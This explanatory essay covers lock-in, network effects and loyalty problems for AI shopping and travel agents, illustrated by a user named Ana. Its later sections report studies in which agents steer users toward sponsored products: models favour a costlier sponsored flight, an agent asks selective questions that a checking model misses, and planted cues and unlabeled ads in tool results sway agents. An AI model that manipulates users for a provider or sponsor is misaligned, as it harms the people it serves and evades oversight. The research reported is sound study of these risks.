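Suppose Ana plans holidays with friends in an app that charges her €5 for each trip she organises, and a rival app is free. Moving her saved trips and learning the new app would take effort that she values at €20, which is her switching cost. If she plans only one more trip, switching would leave her €15 worse off, so the old app can keep charging her. If her agent moves everything for her and the switching cost falls to €2, she gains €3 by leaving. The switching cost arises only once, so someone who organises a trip every month would recover even €20 by the fourth trip.

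Ana also has ten friends on the old app, and sharing plans with each is worth €1 to her. This is a network effect, because the app becomes more valuable to each user as others join. If Ana leaves and her friends stay, she saves €5, spends €2 and loses €10, so she is €7 worse off despite the low switching cost.

Her agent can also let her use both apps at once, which economists call multi-homing. If joining a friend's trip on the old app costs nothing, the agent can follow her friends' plans there and organise Ana's own trips on the new one. She then keeps the €10 benefit, and the newcomer can win her business without persuading ten other people. This is the main reason Marro and Torr expect agents to weaken network effects.

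The old app can still prevent this by blocking the agent or charging people to join. Easier switching also doesn't guarantee lower prices. The economists Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, whom Marro and Torr cite as dissenters, found in 2009 that prices for some packaged goods can be lower when switching is harder, because firms compete more for customers they expect to keep.

### How an agent could keep its users

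The same calculation applies to agents. After two years, Ana's agent has a record of which hotels she disliked and that she avoids flights before eight. A rival agent might be €5 cheaper, but she would have to correct it after several bad bookings before it worked as well for her.

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) predict that a general-purpose agent will be even harder to leave than a platform's website, because it learns about its user from everything she does online. They note that ChatGPT can already refer to all of a user's past conversations and that Google's Gemini can draw on her search history. They also expect large companies to design services that work best with their own agents.

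Shared protocols could weaken this advantage. Much of Ana's history is in her mail and calendar, and a new agent with access to both could work out many of her habits in an afternoon. It would not find the suggestions she rejected or the corrections she typed, which only the old provider has.

Agranat and Gal (2025), in *Fueling Concentration*, think people worry too much about data as a barrier to new AI companies, since rivals can often buy it or do without it. They are more concerned about bargaining power. If one agent buys for 25% of a shop's customers, its provider can threaten to take them elsewhere. The shop, Target in their example, may respond with better prices, which attract more users to the agent and strengthen the provider's next threat. The provider can also combine buyers of different products in one negotiation, such as 20% of flashlight buyers, 15% of tomato buyers and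 10% of mug buyers. Competition law usually requires a larger share of a single market, so it might not apply.

Making it easier to change agents would not solve this problem and could make it worse. If Ana could switch for free, she would have a strong reason to join the agent that already had the most users, because it would offer the best discounts. She would then stay because no smaller agent could match its prices.

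Agranat and Gal offer a theory without measurements. The threat may also be hard to carry out. To punish Target, the agent would have to send some customers to a shop that suits them less well, which a loyal agent shouldn't do. It also can't threaten the only airline that flies Ana's route. Agranat and Gal accept that pooled buying could help consumers against dominant sellers, but they warn that the agent provider might keep the gains.

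### Agents that serve users and agents that serve platforms

Kapoor and colleagues distinguish agent advocates, which act only in their users' interests, from platform agents, which act for the companies that control them. Their category of platform agents includes a service's own assistant, but also an agent that works on every airline's website if its provider uses it to gain the kind of power over transactions that Amazon or Google has now.

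The distinction depends on three features of any go-between:

- whether it represents one side, as a lawyer does, or deals for both, as a matchmaker does;
- whether it advances the interests of the people it serves or takes value for itself;
- how far it determines what those people can do with each other.

An agent that earns a commission from one airline and shows Ana only three fares serves her poorly, even if it follows every rule of MCP. Open protocols determine which services an agent can reach, but not whose interests it serves. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) describe developers, platforms and advertisers as possible "shadow principals", whose aims an agent may pursue alongside its user's.

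Kapoor and colleagues want advocates to run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, preferably with openly available models. Otherwise, the model's supplier could change its policy and cut off the advocate's access. They concede that many people may prefer a platform agent for its convenience, and that nobody knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty. A company that builds advocates also needs income, so it may later turn them into platform agents. This danger would be much smaller if users could leave as soon as they noticed the change.

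### What Ana could take to another agent

**Memory.** Ana can take some of her agent's memory with her. The EU's right to export personal data covers what she has provided to a company, but generally not what the company has inferred from it. In October 2025, Anthropic began letting Claude users import memories from other assistants as text and export their own. Text can easily record a fact such as "prefers aisle seats", but it may not capture the judgment an agent has built up from hundreds of small choices.

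Goodman, in Tech Policy Press, traces such rights back to telephone numbers. A 1996 US law required landline companies to let departing customers keep their numbers, and the regulator later extended the rule to mobile phones, which increased competition. Unlike a phone number, which works the same way with any company, the same memories may lead two agents to different conclusions.

**Permissions.** Ana can't hand her old agent's OAuth access to a new one, so she has to approve the new agent at each service and should revoke the old one's access. For five services that might take ten minutes, which is closer to the €2 switching cost than to the €20 one. Requiring new approvals makes sense because a permission that moved freely between agents would be easier to steal. The delegation token that South and colleagues proposed would let her sign the same limits again for a new agent. But a service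 that admits her old agent may refuse the new one, whatever transfer method she uses.

Protocols that no single firm controls now exist for connecting agents to tools and to each other, since MCP and A2A both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. Marro and Torr also want agent software to translate between protocols, so that users aren't cut off if companies split into rival camps. A neutral foundation makes it easier for a new agent to connect to Ana's airline, but it doesn't oblige her old provider to release what it knows about her.

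### Deals with shops and rival commerce protocols

Shopping already has competing protocols. In September 2025, OpenAI announced Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT, together with an Agentic Commerce Protocol for shops. Google has been recruiting shops to a rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol.

OpenAI's announcement shows how a deal with shops could affect what users buy. Shops would pay a fee on each completed purchase, which OpenAI said wouldn't influence its product results. But if several shops sold the same product, ChatGPT would consider whether each shop had enabled Instant Checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this would improve the customer's experience, and it may, since a purchase with fewer steps is more likely to go through, but it also gives shops a reason to enable Instant Checkout.

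Such deals could lead to lock-in if a shop supported only one protocol or gave one agent better terms. Ana's choice of agent would then determine where she could shop, and the agent with the most shops would attract the most users, who would attract more shops. Two protocols can exist without this happening, because a shop can support both. Translation software could help a rival agent read a shop's catalogue, but it couldn't provide a discount that the shop had promised to another agent.

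### Experiments on steering

An agent can steer Ana towards a seller without locking her in. She is locked in if she would prefer another agent but stays because leaving costs too much. But the two problems make each other worse. If leaving would cost her €20, her provider could steer her into spending an extra €19 in total, and she would have no financial reason to leave even if she noticed.

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had agents choose one of eight products on a mock shopping page. They randomly varied each product's position, price, ratings and labels. With Claude Sonnet 4, a product that was chosen 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner was chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. The other models chose more often from different columns. Telling the agents to ignore position didn't reduce the bias much, and it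 persisted when they received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a page. A shared commerce protocol therefore wouldn't remove this bias by itself.

Labels also affected agents' choices. For a product that an agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time, a "Sponsored" label reduced the figure to about 8–9%, while the shop's "Overall Pick" label raised it to between 20% and 43%. These biases were found in 2025 models, and other models may behave differently. One update to Gemini reversed its preference from the bottom row to the top. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) also found that misleading cues planted in worse options could lead capable models to choose them.

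Agents may treat sponsors differently when their provider tells them to. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models a choice between two flights, with the sponsored one costing nearly twice as much. According to a summary by the marketing site Goodie, the models received only a mild suggestion to favour the sponsor, yet 18 of 23 recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended it 28% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 83%. If the summary is accurate, the provider's instructions may matter more than any bias against advertising from the model's training.

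A provider could also steer users by choosing which questions its agent asks. In *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, Li (2026) describes a shopper choosing between two pairs of headphones with the same battery life. One pair is far better on the quality she cares about most, and the other is far more comfortable. The agent asks only whether comfort or battery life matters more to her. She truthfully answers "comfort", and the agent recommends the more comfortable pair, even though the other pair suits her better.

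Li tested this on 40 simulated cases in which a separate model recommended a product without knowing the sponsor. When the questions were neutral, that model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. A mild commercial instruction to the model asking the questions changed nothing, but an explicit instruction to leave out the rival's main strength raised the figure to 70%. The shoppers and their preferences were artificial, so the test shows that the method can work, not that any company uses it. The test also exposes a gap in the action records that Warner's bill would require, because another model checked 20 of the manipulated conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answers.

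Li summarises two experiments by Salvi and colleagues with 2,012 people, who chose sponsored e-books much more often when a chatbot tried to persuade them than when the books were placed in search results. Like the tests on models, these experiments didn't measure whether anyone found it hard to change agents.

### Advertisements inside tools

Ana's agent may also meet advertising that doesn't come from its provider. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, examined 101,363 MCP endpoints that required no sign-in and found evidence of advertising at 579 (0.57%). In test queries, 226 servers returned ads. On about half of these, the server's operator had inserted the ads itself, often as links that earn it a commission. Only 9.3% of the ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and about 65% of the links hid their destination.

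The share is small, though the count leaves out servers that require sign-in, which include many commercial services. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, agents chose a product less often when it was labeled as sponsored, so an operator earns more by leaving the label off. Pouryousef and colleagues propose a standard field in MCP results that would identify each ad, its advertiser and where its link leads, so that Ana's application could show her this information whatever the model wrote. Changing agents wouldn't protect her from these ads, since her next agent might call the same server.

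### Business software and customer data

Restrictions by business software firms are more directly relevant to lock-in, but they keep customers tied to the services rather than to agent providers. Pattison and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that many companies that store business customers' data online had begun blocking outside agents in recent months, citing a news report but giving no count. In an earlier example, Slack, the workplace messaging service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms in May 2025 to bar other firms' software from copying messages in bulk or keeping them long-term, even if the customer agreed.

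Suppose Ana's employer has ten years of messages in Slack and wants an outside agent that can search them together with its email and contracts. If the agent can't keep an index of the messages, it may answer more slowly or miss something, which makes Salesforce's own agents more attractive. Pattison and colleagues hope that customers will move to software firms without such restrictions. But an employer with ten years of records and a thousand trained staff would find it far harder to switch than Ana does with her travel app, and the software firm keeps out the agent that might have made switching easier.

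Salesforce can point to a real danger, since attackers stole customer records through Drift three months after Slack changed its terms. The theft is a good reason to limit bulk copying by any agent, including Salesforce's own. But if a firm lets its own agent build an index and forbids an equally secure rival from doing so, protecting customers' data is no longer a convincing reason for the restriction.
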